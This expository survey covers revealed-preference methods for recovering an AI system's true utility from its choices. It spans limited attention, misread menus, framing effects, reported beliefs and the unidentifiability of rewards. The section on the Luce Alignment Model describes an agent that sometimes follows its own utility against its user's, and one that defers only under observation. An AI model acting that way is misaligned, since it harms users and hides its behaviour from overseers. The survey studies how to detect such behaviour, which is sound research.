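In their example, someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the observer should trust the choice of x. An eye doctor's finding that the person is blind, or a brain scan showing damage to the visual system, would justify the same conclusion.

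For the cloud services, the evidence could be a log showing that the web page stopped loading before A appeared whenever B came first. Such a log would show that the model didn't see the full menu, but not which service it prefers. The observer would discard those choices, and P* would then rank A above B.

Asking the model which of its two answers it stands by is less useful. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice between choices a *meta-choice* and treat it as one more choice in the data. Adding it can only reduce the number of pairs P* ranks. An observer who lets the meta-choice overrule the other choices is assuming that it deserves more authority, and a further meta-choice might contradict the first.

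Bernheim and Rangel accept that an agent's choices are not enough to judge its welfare if most of them are suspect. They give severe dementia as a possible example and suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. For a badly distorted AI system, the equivalent would be to use the choices of a similar system without the distortion, but the observer would need some reason to think that the two systems have the same utility.

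### Options the system overlooked

An agent's choices sometimes contain evidence about what it noticed. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies an agent that picks the best of the options it considers, which may be only part of the menu. Without any restriction on what it considers, the agent could have ignored everything except the option it chose, so its choices would reveal nothing about its ranking.

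Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume an *attention filter*. If the agent considers only the options Γ(S) on menu S and ignores y, it still considers exactly those options after y is removed.

Suppose the agent chooses x from a menu, then chooses something else after the observer removes y. If it had ignored y, it would have considered the same options both times and chosen x again. This apparent inconsistency therefore reveals that the agent considered y and preferred x to y.

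These comparisons and the chains they form are all that the choices reveal under this assumption. The choices fit the model exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle. This is because, for any ranking that agrees with the comparisons, we can suppose that on each menu the agent considers only its choice and the options ranked below it, so its choice is the best option it considers. Every ignored option ranks above the choice. Removing one can't have changed the choice, because that would have revealed that the choice ranks above the ignored option.

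In the cyclical example, the system chose A from all three options. Removing B changes its choice to C, so the system prefers A to B. Removing C does not change its choice, so C's rank remains unknown. C may be the best option, and the system noticed it only in {A, C}. Or C may be the worst, and the system chose it from {A, C} because it overlooked A.

If the choices satisfy WARP, removing an unchosen option never changes the choice, so the method reveals nothing about the ranking. Such a system may have considered every option or only the ones it chose. The observer can recover the full ranking by assuming that the system always considers at least two options, because each choice from a pair then reveals a preference.

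### Menus the system misread

An AI system may also consider options that aren't on the menu. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and receives one from a political science journal, because the AI understood "economics" more broadly than the user did.

In this model, an *interpretation operator* I turns the actual menu S into I(S), the menu as the AI interprets it. The AI recommends the best option in I(S) according to a fixed ranking. The only restriction is *monotonicity*, which means that if S is contained in T, then I(S) is contained in I(T). For example, an AI that misunderstands both "economics" and "social science" must still treat economics as part of social science.

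Suppose the AI recommends y from a menu S, and x from a larger menu T that contains S. It must have considered y in S and so, by monotonicity, also in T. Since it recommended x from T, it ranks x above y. Kops and Tsakas prove that these comparisons, and those that follow by chaining them together, are all that the recommendations reveal about the ranking.

Their test, the *No Shifted Cycles* axiom, rules out cycles in these comparisons. Here c(S) is the recommendation from menu S, and each menu S_i is contained in T_i, for i from 1 to n + 1. If c(S_i) = x_i for every i, and c(T_i) = x_{i+1} for i from 1 to n, then c(T_{n+1}) can't be x_1. Recommendations fit the model exactly when they satisfy this axiom.

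Kops and Tsakas describe a case with three options in which the recommendations establish the order of only two, as the following recommendations do.

| Menu | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| B | B |
| C | B |
| A, B | A |
| A, C | A |
| B, C | B |
| A, B, C | A |

An AI would make these recommendations if it ranked A above B and mistook C for B, perhaps because C is a new service with a similar name. The observer learns that A ranks above B, but C could be first, second or last, so a user whose favourite is C can't tell whether the AI also ranks it first. If the AI had ever recommended C, its recommendation from the full menu would show either that another option ranks above C or that C ranks above everything else the AI has recommended.

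### Stronger conditions on interpretation

Kops and Tsakas recover the whole ranking by assuming *double monotonicity*, which means that I(S) is contained in I(T) exactly when S is contained in T. They prove that under this condition the AI can only relabel the options. It takes each option for exactly one option and never takes two options for the same one. The AI in the table fails this condition because it reads both B and C as B.

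Suppose instead that an AI reads A as B, B as C, and C as A, and that it ranks them A, B, C. From {B, C} it recommends A, which isn't on the menu. The observer can learn how the AI reads the options by offering each one alone. The AI recommends B when offered only A, C when offered only B, and A when offered only C. It therefore read {B, C} as a choice between C and A, and preferred A. Interpreting its choices from the other two pairs the same way gives the full ranking.

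The recommendations are still wrong for the user, because the labels don't match. Kops and Tsakas add a condition called *idempotence*, under which interpreting a menu twice has the same result as interpreting it once. The only relabelling that meets this condition leaves every label unchanged, so the AI reads every menu correctly and its recommendations satisfy WARP. Conversely, any recommendations that satisfy WARP fit this version of the model.

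*Groundedness* requires every recommendation to come from the actual menu. With this restriction alone, the observer learns nothing about the AI's ranking, because the AI might have had only the recommended option in mind each time. Groundedness and monotonicity together again imply WARP and reveal the full ranking. An AI that picks A when A is the only option must also have A in mind on every larger menu containing A, so it can't overlook any option.

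The restrictions lead to different conclusions about the system that chose A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and A from all three.

| Restriction | What the choices reveal |
|---|---|
| The better option of any two wins at least once | A above B, and B above C |
| Attention filter | A above B |
| Monotonicity and groundedness | No ranking fits |

If a system's choices are consistent, in the sense that they satisfy WARP, the observer can infer a complete ranking under monotonicity and groundedness but none of it under the attention filter. The results differ because the restrictions make different assumptions about whether a system can overlook an option on a long menu that it would recognise on a short one.

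### Whether language models meet the conditions

Monotonicity is plausible when a menu is a category, since a capable model knows that economics is a social science. It is much less plausible for long lists. An agent violates monotonicity if it recommends a product that is the only search result but misses the same product among thirty. More often, an option noticed in a long list is also noticed when other options are removed. Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss this property as a possible extra restriction on their model.

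The attention filter suits an agent that reads only the first ten results, or compares only the cheapest and fastest services, because removing an entry the agent ignores doesn't change what it considers. But the filter fails if the agent reads a fixed share of the list.

Suppose an agent reads the first half of any list, rounding up, and ranks three services C, B, A from best to worst. When the list is A, B, C, it reads A and B and chooses B. Without C, the list has two entries, so the agent reads only A and chooses it. The observer sees the choice change when C disappears and concludes that the agent prefers B to C. In fact the agent prefers C but never read it. Its choices from the other pairs reveal no further preferences, so the observer finds no cycle that would expose the error.

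This kind of failure is more likely with language models because they process the whole prompt together, so an option that has no chance of being chosen can still affect how the model treats the others. An experimenter could check for this by deleting products that the agent never opened and seeing whether its choice changes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, provides a realistic shopping website suited to this test, where researchers can control products' attributes and add persuasive cues.

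Double monotonicity would hold if a faulty table matched each product name with another product's code. It poorly describes ordinary confusion, in which a model mistakes an unfamiliar product for a familiar one but still recognises the familiar one. The observer can check for such confusion by offering each option alone and seeing whether any two produce the same recommendation. Groundedness is even easier to check, and a shop can enforce it by rejecting orders for items that aren't on the list.

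The models of attention and interpretation also treat a menu as an unordered set and assume the system always makes the same choice from it. If the order of options affects a language model's choices, the observer has to keep the order fixed or analyse each order separately. Kops and Tsakas leave random choice for future work.

### The dispute over models of choice

Economists disagree about whether an observer needs a model of how the agent chooses. Bernheim and Rangel argue that no model is needed, because a utility constructed from choices only summarises them and so can't settle conflicts among those choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, defend using models but acknowledge some problems with doing so. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, quotes their description of the task as finding a "way to disrespect choice".

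Rubinstein and Salant show that a model of how an agent chooses can rank options that P* leaves unranked. Suppose an agent's choices fit the ranking C, A, B on Mondays and A, C, B on Fridays. P* ranks A and C above B but leaves A and C unranked against each other. Now suppose the agent considers options in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best available if none is, and that its standards vary from day to day. On Monday it passed over A and took C, so A wasn't good enough. C must therefore be better than A, whether C was good enough or only the best available. The Friday choices also fit this ranking if the agent's standards were lower that day and A was good enough.

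A model can also contradict P*. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket and truly ranks four products t, x, z, y. Each aisle holds two products. The shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them, never puts x and y in the same aisle, and puts t in the first aisle only if space remains after placing everything else.

| Products in stock | First aisle | Choice |
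|---|---|---|
| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

The shopper never buys x when y is in stock, because x is then in the second aisle. P* therefore wrongly ranks y above x. The attention filter correctly ranks x above y. Removing y changes the choice from z to x, so z is better than y. Removing z then changes the choice from x to t, so x is better than z.

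Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the shopper had the wrong menu in mind, so the observer should discard the misleading choices. But this would remove every choice in which x and y were both in stock, leaving P* with no evidence about the pair. The observer would also need to know about the aisles, since the choices between x and y don't conflict.

Rubinstein and Salant give a similar reversal for reported rankings. An agent ranks four options C, B, A, D on one occasion and D, B, A, C on another. Suppose that any mistake that reverses two options also reverses everything between them. Then the only possible true rankings are C, A, B, D and D, A, B, C. Both put A above B, although both reports put B above A. Under either true ranking, one report swaps only A and B, and the other reverses the whole order, as a language model might if it read a rating scale backwards.

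Both examples show that agreement across frames isn't enough to establish a true preference. But they depend on carefully chosen procedures, so they aren't evidence that such reversals are common.

As with corrections, several models often fit the same choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) gives a cyclical dataset that both limited attention and *shortlisting* can explain. In shortlisting, an agent eliminates options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) offer some reassurance in *Limited attention and models of choice*, which shows that many models of choice are equivalent to limited attention with extra conditions on the filter, and that the limited-attention versions support the preferences inferred from the original models.

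*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes the more basic objection that such models often represent a rational agent inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices, and assume without argument that the inner agent is rational.

Applied economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions, according to Rees-Jones (2024) in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis*. For recovering a true utility, the model-based side has the better argument, because P* also relies on an assumption about the distortion. It assumes that a better option wins at least once, which is less explicit than an attention filter. The case for a model is even stronger if the observer can check how an AI system received its menu.

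### Distortions present in every frame

The assumption behind P* fails when every frame contains the same distortion. Suppose the earlier system, which overvalues computing time, puts a weight of between 0.7 and 0.9 on hours, depending on the wording, when the true weight is 0.5. It never chooses (6, 6) when (9.6, 2.4) is available, so P* ranks (9.6, 2.4) higher, although (6, 6) is truly better.

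More wordings can't fully correct this. A wording that lowered the weight below about 0.66 would lead the system to choose (6, 6), and P* would then leave the two bundles unranked. No wording could make P* rank (6, 6) higher, because the earlier choices of (9.6, 2.4) would still be in the data. The observer would have to discard those choices, but Bernheim and Rangel's reason for discarding a choice doesn't apply here, because the system identified the bundles on the menu correctly and valued them incorrectly.

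The models of attention and interpretation have the same weakness. They recover the ranking that a system applies to the options it has in mind, so if the system always overvalues computing time, the recovered ranking contains that error.

An observer who knows the direction of a distortion can do better. In another example from Rubinstein and Salant, a website highlights some products, which can improve their position relative to the others but never worsen it. An agent who chooses a product without highlighting over another product truly prefers it, but the observer learns nothing when the agent chooses a highlighted product. If a shop always puts a best-seller badge on C and an agent always buys C, P* ranks C first, while this method leaves C's rank undetermined.

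The same reasoning applies to the system that overvalues computing time. If the observer knows that the distortion can only favour hours, they can trust a choice of the bundle with fewer hours. With a weight of 0.8, the system chooses (8, 4) over (9, 2), and (8, 4) also has the higher true utility. The observer discards the system's choice of (9.6, 2.4) over (6, 6). But the observer can't tell from the choices alone which good the distortion favours, and one who guessed that it favours batches would keep the false comparison and discard the true one.

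## The view that additional data can replace assumptions

An observer who can't tell whether an agent overvalues computing time or labelled examples could check what the person it works for would choose. If that person would buy (6, 6) where the agent buys (9.6, 2.4), the agent overvalues computing time. On this view, revealed preference tests fall short because menus and choices are too little evidence, and the right extra observations can replace assumptions about the distortion. Researchers have tried adding the user's own choices, the system's choices under opposed frames, its reported beliefs, and the facts that made each choice right or wrong, but all of these methods still require some assumptions.

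### The user's own choices

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf, sometimes following the person's utility u and sometimes its own utility v. Under either utility, it follows the *Luce rule*, which picks each option with a probability proportional to its utility. An option with utility 3 therefore wins three times as often as one with utility 1, so the ratios between utilities matter here as well as their order. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent chooses option x from menu S with probability

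ρ(x, S) = α u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the total utilities of the options in S. The weight α measures *compliance*, the probability that the agent defers to the person. *Alignment* is the similarity between u and v. If the agent's job is to express the user's preferences, u is the true utility and v is the source of the distortion. A researcher who wants to know what the agent itself values would reverse these roles.

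Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent chooses among cloud services A, B and C, with u = (3, 1, 1) and v = (1, 1, 3).

| Menu | User's choices | Agent's choices under v | Agent's observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 5/8, 3/8 |
| A, B, C | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |

The agent's odds of choosing A over B are 5:3 when only those two are available and 2:1 when C is added. A single Luce rule could not produce this shift, because under such a rule a new option takes the same proportion of choices from each existing one. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Here C wins mostly when the agent follows its own utility, so adding C raises the share of A and B choices made when the agent follows the user from half to two-thirds. Because the user strongly prefers A to B, this raises the odds of A over B.

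The observer can work out α from the shift if they also have the user's choices, which give u directly. They can try a value of α, subtract the user's contribution from the agent's choices, and check whether the remainder follows a Luce rule, which requires the odds of A over B to be the same on both menus. With α = 0.25, the remaining odds are 7:5 when the menu is the pair A and B and 5:3 when it has all three options, so this value is wrong. With α = 0.5, the remaining odds are 1:1 on both menus, and the remaining choices give v = (1, 1, 3).

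Suleymanov derives a formula that makes the search unnecessary. Write S for the full menu, T for the pair, and h for the user's choice probabilities. Then α is the ratio of

ρ(A, S)ρ(B, T) − ρ(B, S)ρ(A, T)

to

ρ(A, S)h(B, T) + h(A, S)ρ(B, T) − ρ(B, S)h(A, T) − h(B, S)ρ(A, T).

The first expression measures how much the agent's odds change between menus. The second measures the errors from using the agent's odds on one menu to predict the user's odds on the other, and the reverse. They equal 1/40 and 1/20 in the example, so α is 0.5.

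Some comparisons contain no information about α. For example, the odds of choosing A over C are 1:1 whether the menu has only those two options or is the full menu. Even the informative shifts can be small. A's share of the choices between A and B rises only from 62.5% to 66.7%, and an observer would need roughly 2,000 such choices from each menu to detect the change reliably. It is much easier to collect that many choices from a language model than from a shopper.

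This method cannot distinguish a fully compliant agent from a fully aligned one, because both make exactly the user's choices, the first whatever its own preferences and the second whatever its level of compliance. Suleymanov explains that the difference matters if the agent changes. A slight shift in an aligned agent's preferences does the user little harm, but even a small drop in compliance could do significant harm if a compliant agent's preferences are very different from the user's.

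The method also assumes that α is the same on every menu. This assumption is partly testable. Suleymanov proves that the data fit the model if and only if they satisfy five conditions, one of which is that every informative comparison implies the same α. In the example, comparing B with C also gives 0.5. An agent that deferred to its user only on short menus would usually fail the test.

Passing the test doesn't establish what v represents. For example, v = (1, 1, 3) could mean that the agent values C most, or that it responds to a best-seller badge on C whenever it ignores the user. The badge could also influence the user, and then u would contain the distortion too. An experimenter can avoid this second problem by inventing a user and generating the user's choices from a chosen u, as Suleymanov suggests.

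### Two utilities without labels

Outside a laboratory, the observer may see only the agent's choices. Swapping u and v and replacing α with 1 − α leaves those choices unchanged, so the observer can't tell which utility belongs to the user. In the example, the user could prefer A and the agent could prefer C, or the other way round.

Suleymanov shows that, with at least four options and apart from exceptional parameter values, the agent's choices determine everything except which utilities are the user's and which are the agent's. In one example, the utilities of four options are (1, 2, 4, 5) for the user and (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) for the agent, and α is 0.75. The observer sets the first option's utility to 1 and solves a cubic equation for each of the others. For the second option, the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. The first two are the user's and the agent's utilities for the option,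 and the third is spurious. The observer then calculates the α that each pair of solutions implies and keeps the pairs whose α is the same across all the options.

The observer then knows that the agent follows one ranking 75% of the time and the exact reverse 25% of the time. This shows that the agent and the user disagree, but not whether the agent usually serves the user or usually works against them. Assuming that α is above one half would answer that question, but it would also rule out the worst case by assumption.

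Suleymanov proposes comparing compliance in the laboratory and the field to detect an agent that defers to its user only under observation. The laboratory data could also supply the missing label if they include the same user's choices, because the observer could then identify which of the two utilities recovered from the field is that user's u. This would work even if the agent complied fully in the laboratory and its choices there revealed nothing about v.

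### Choices under opposed frames

An observer with no record of a user's choices can instead compare choices made under frames that push in opposite directions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study people who choose between two options, each seen under only one of two frames. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation has little to say here, because nobody's choices are on record in both frames. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

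1. The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. The frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% share it when they have to opt out to avoid sharing. By the fourth assumption, the 40% who opt in would also have shared their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. These 75% choose consistently, and 40/75, or about 53%, of them prefer to share their data. The remaining 25% follow the default and could prefer either option, so the share of all customers who prefer to share their data is between 40% and 65%.

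Goldin and Reck applied the method to a company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Participation was 49.1% among employees hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees would choose consistently, and 77.7% of these prefer to enrol. Any conclusion about the whole workforce depends on what the observer assumes about the employees who follow the default.

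| Additional assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They like enrolment no more than consistent employees do | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

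Without the fourth assumption, the observer could conclude only that at least 35% of employees prefer to enrol. The data give some guidance about the others. Groups of employees who chose more consistently were also keener to enrol, which is evidence against assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees have the same preferences.

Further observations can narrow the range. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects people's sensitivity to the frame but not their preferences, such as time pressure. In their illustration, such a change moves the two data-sharing figures from 40% and 65% to 45% and 50%. Now 95% of customers choose consistently, and between 45% and 50% of all customers prefer to share. A quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share, compared with about half of those who were already consistent. This suggests that the two groups differ, so the observer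 shouldn't assume they have the same preferences.

Part of this is easier with language models. A person's second answer may depend on their first, but an experimenter can give a model the same task in both orders, starting afresh each time. The observer can then see which choices are consistent and no longer needs the second or fourth assumption. More reasoning time might also make a model less sensitive to order, though the observer would have to assume that the extra time doesn't change what the model prefers.

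The third assumption is harder to replace. Goldin and Reck describe people who give too much weight to immediate rewards and also tend to follow defaults. Some of them choose a small early payment over a larger later one regardless of the default, so the method wrongly classifies them as preferring the early payment. The method would also give a wrong result for the earlier system that overvalues computing time however the choice is worded.

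### Reported beliefs

When outcomes are uncertain, a choice depends on both beliefs and values. A system that tells a patient they are healthy may assign disease a low probability, or may give little weight to missing it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate beliefs from values by asking a language model for the probability of disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

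The model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Let p be its reported probability of disease, and let c_FP, c_FN and c_D be the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. The expected costs are

- (1 − p)c_FP for diagnosing the disease,
- p c_FN for ruling it out,
- c_D for deferring.

Yamin and colleagues assume that the model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−expected cost), so actions with lower expected cost are more likely but not certain. They then find the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. They interpret only the ratios between these costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect as halving the randomness.

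An example without randomness shows how decisions reveal the ratios. Suppose a model rules out the disease below a probability of 10%, diagnoses it above 60%, and defers in between. At 60%, diagnosing and deferring must have equal expected costs, so a deferral costs 0.4 times as much as a false alarm. At 10%, ruling out the disease and deferring must have equal expected costs, so a missed case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm.

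The study covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. It tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected loss, given its reported probability and different estimates of its losses. For the last column, the researchers added the model's earlier probability estimate to the decision prompt and inferred the losses again.

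| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred with the probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

How bad the models said each kind of error was turned out to be a poor guide to their decisions. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the disease in general didn't reliably help. An observer therefore can't just ask a model what it values instead of inferring its values from its choices.

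The comparison favors the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were tested on. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A low cost of deferral explains those decisions almost perfectly, but the decisions reveal very little about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms.

A stronger test is whether beliefs and costs can change separately. Yamin and colleagues gave models accurate probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used costs inferred from the new decisions. Seeing a probability made the models more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

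Prompts that specified the costs worked more as intended. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56, or 0.91 when the costs were inferred from the new decisions. Both of the higher correlations are raised by using the same decisions to make the predictions and to test them. Even so, the results suggest that the framework describes changes in costs better than changes in beliefs.

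They also leave the observer with two as-if utilities for the same model, one with a probability in the prompt and one without. GPT-5 with high reasoning was perfectly consistent when the prompt included a probability, but that doesn't make the utility recovered from those choices the true one. The probability may have helped the model express its values or distorted them.

### When the reported belief is wrong

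An error in the reported belief causes an error in the inferred costs. Suppose the model that rules out disease below 10% and diagnoses it above 60% overstates its beliefs when asked, reporting 20% when it believes 10% and 80% when it believes 60%. The observer sees it switch from ruling out to deferring at 20%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 80%. The observer then infers that a deferral costs 0.2 times as much as a false alarm and that a missed case costs the same as a false alarm. The true ratios are 0.4 and 4. The wrong costs fit every decision perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the data.

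Yamin and colleagues checked several ways that reported beliefs could be unreliable. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed it by less than 2%. Specifying the costs in the prompt that asked for probabilities made little difference for GPT-5 but a larger one for Llama.

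These checks address noise and wording more than a constant bias. Another check was whether the patient's true condition helped predict the decision once the reported probability was known. If it did, the report would be missing information the model used to decide. But a model that always reports 20% when its belief is 10% would pass, because its report contains the same information as its belief.

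Comparing the reports with actual rates of disease also wouldn't show whether the reports match the model's beliefs. If only 10% of patients with a reported risk of 20% are ill, the model may have misreported a correct belief or accurately reported a mistaken one. The observer should correct the reported probabilities only in the first case.

### Data on what was true

An observer can avoid asking about beliefs by recording which patients were actually ill. Economists call a record that pairs choices with the relevant facts *state-dependent choice data*. Such data are hard to obtain for most human decisions, but Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) point out in *Modeling Machine Learning* that ordinary tests of machine learning produce them, because researchers compare predictions with known answers.

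The basic test is *no improving action switches*, which requires that the system could not have reduced its losses by replacing every instance of one action with another. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives an example with two possible answers and a reward for matching the truth. In that example, the test requires only that each answer be right at least as often as it is wrong.

If the relative severity of errors is unknown, the same condition puts limits on it. Suppose a system either diagnoses a disease or rules it out, and 60% of the patients it diagnoses and 10% of those it clears are ill. For every 100 patients diagnosed, clearing them instead would avoid 40 false alarms but miss 60 cases, so a missed case must be at least two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. For every 100 patients cleared, diagnosing them instead would catch 10 cases but cause 90 false alarms, so a missed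 case can be at most 9 times as bad.

These limits don't depend on reported beliefs, but they assume that the system interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose the system's utilities make a missed case 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should clear a patient only if the risk is below 1 in 16. If it mistakes a 10% risk for 2%, it will clear patients whom it should diagnose. The observer will then conclude that the ratio is at most 9, when it is actually 15.

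Caplin and colleagues tested the condition on a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images, about 1.3% of which showed the disease. In training, they weighted errors by β on images with pneumonia and by 1 − β on the others. If the network minimises this weighted loss, the odds implied by its confidence score should equal the true odds of pneumonia multiplied by β/(1 − β). With β = 0.99, an image with a 1.3% chance of showing pneumonia should receive a score of about 56%.

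The network's scores closely followed this pattern. Someone who took a score of 56% as the probability of disease would be badly misled, but anyone who knew β could reverse the distortion. An observer who didn't know β could estimate it by comparing the scores with the actual rates of pneumonia.

That estimate would again assume correct beliefs. A network that gave both kinds of error equal weight but overestimated the odds of pneumonia 99-fold would produce the same scores. Caplin and colleagues raise a similar question about consistently overconfident algorithms, which could have either biased beliefs or a distorted loss function. In their experiment they set the loss, so they didn't have to infer it from the scores.

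The weights can also affect what a system learns. When loss was measured with β = 0.99, the network trained with β = 0.7 had a slightly lower loss (0.01365) than the one trained with β = 0.99 (0.01370). If the network chose the best available way to learn, training with a given β should produce the lowest loss measured with that β. The difference is small, but the researchers' statistical test rejected this model of learning.

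The results could still be explained by a network that acts as if some ways of learning are more costly than others. Caplin and Dean introduced the relevant test, *no improving attention cycles*, in 2015. It works much like GARP. Suppose the network trained for each task instead used what the network for another task had learned, with the exchanges forming a cycle. The total cost of learning would stay the same, so the total loss should not fall. The X-ray results were consistent with this condition.

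An observer who allows for hidden costs has another unknown to infer. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) treats both the utility and the cost of learning as unknown and recovers a set of utility-cost pairs that explain an image classifier's decisions equally well. Caplin and colleagues could test for learning costs without this ambiguity because they knew the loss function. A language model that shops for someone has no training loss that specifies how it should value the products.

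## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate utility from distortion

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behaviour can substitute for a known loss function. If an observer places no restriction on the possible distortions, they argue, even a complete record of what the system would do in every situation provides no information about its true utility. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

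### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann write about an AI that tries to learn what a human wants, but the mathematics is the same for any agent. The agent moves between *states* by taking actions. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each state and represents the agent's true utility. The agent's *policy* π specifies which action it takes in each state. A *planner* p is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes everything rational or irrational about how the agent pursues what it wants. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

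The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R. The central theorem is that for every π and every R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

The observer in this theorem can already predict everything the agent will do, so further observation would add nothing. The observer lacks only the division of the policy into what the agent wants and how it pursues it.

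### The theorem for a record of choices

A planner is the same kind of object as a distortion, so the distortion model F could contain every possible planner. For any dataset D, F would then contain the rule that returns D regardless of the utility, so every utility would belong to I(D, F). A violation of GARP would show that the system doesn't always pick the best option, but it wouldn't rule out any utility.

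Suppose a system picks task A over B, B over C, and A over C. There are 6 possible true rankings without ties and 8 possible sets of three choices. A planner maps each ranking to a set of choices, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible planners. For each ranking, exactly 8⁵ = 32,768 planners produce the observed choices. An observer who considered all planners equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the true ranking from the choices.

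The proof relies on a planner that ignores the reward, which arguably shouldn't count as a planner. Excluding such planners still isn't enough to separate utility from distortion, as shown in the table, where each row is a separate assumption.

| Assumption about the planner | Planners that satisfy it | Rankings that fit the choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262,144 | 6 |
| Different rankings always lead to different choices | 20,160 | 6 |
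| The names of the tasks make no difference | 8 | 6 |
| It always picks the better task, or always the worse | 2 | 2 |
| It always picks the better task | 1 | 1 |

Every planner in the second row responds to the reward, but all six rankings remain possible. The planners in the third row also treat the tasks even-handedly. One of them favours the second-best task, then the best, then the worst, so a system with that planner and the true ranking B, A, C would make the observed choices. The fourth assumption is the first to exclude any ranking, but it leaves both A, B, C and the reverse.

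If the system had instead picked C over A, its choices would form a cycle. The first three assumptions would still allow all six rankings, and the last two would allow none. The observer therefore learns something from inconsistent choices only after making a strong assumption about the planner.

### The ambiguity that experiments can reduce

Ng and Russell had already found, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so optimal behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. This milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows that the agent makes no mistakes.

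Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why behaviour can fail to identify an agent's rewards. The first is that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes what an optimal agent does. The second is that the observer may have watched the agent in too few environments. If an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x, the observer can't tell whether it also values square y a little. But if the observer moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent now goes to y, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how much compared with x.

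An experimenter who can design any environment can find the whole reward function, up to the choice of units, to any desired accuracy. The experimenter first identifies the best and worst states by having the agent choose directly between states. In every other state, the agent then chooses whether to stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals the value of that state. Since one environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

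Amin and Singh's method requires an optimal agent. If the agent always did the worst thing available, the same experiments would converge just as quickly on the reverse of its true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Observing the agent in more environments won't necessarily remove this ambiguity.

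For agents that are neither optimal nor completely unknown, the result depends on what the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning and assumes only that its average shortfall from the best policy eventually falls to zero. In general, the observer can then infer the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing about how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes an exponential choice rule like the one Yamin and colleagues used, under which the agent makes worse mistakes less often, the observer can use those mistakes to estimate the full reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error.

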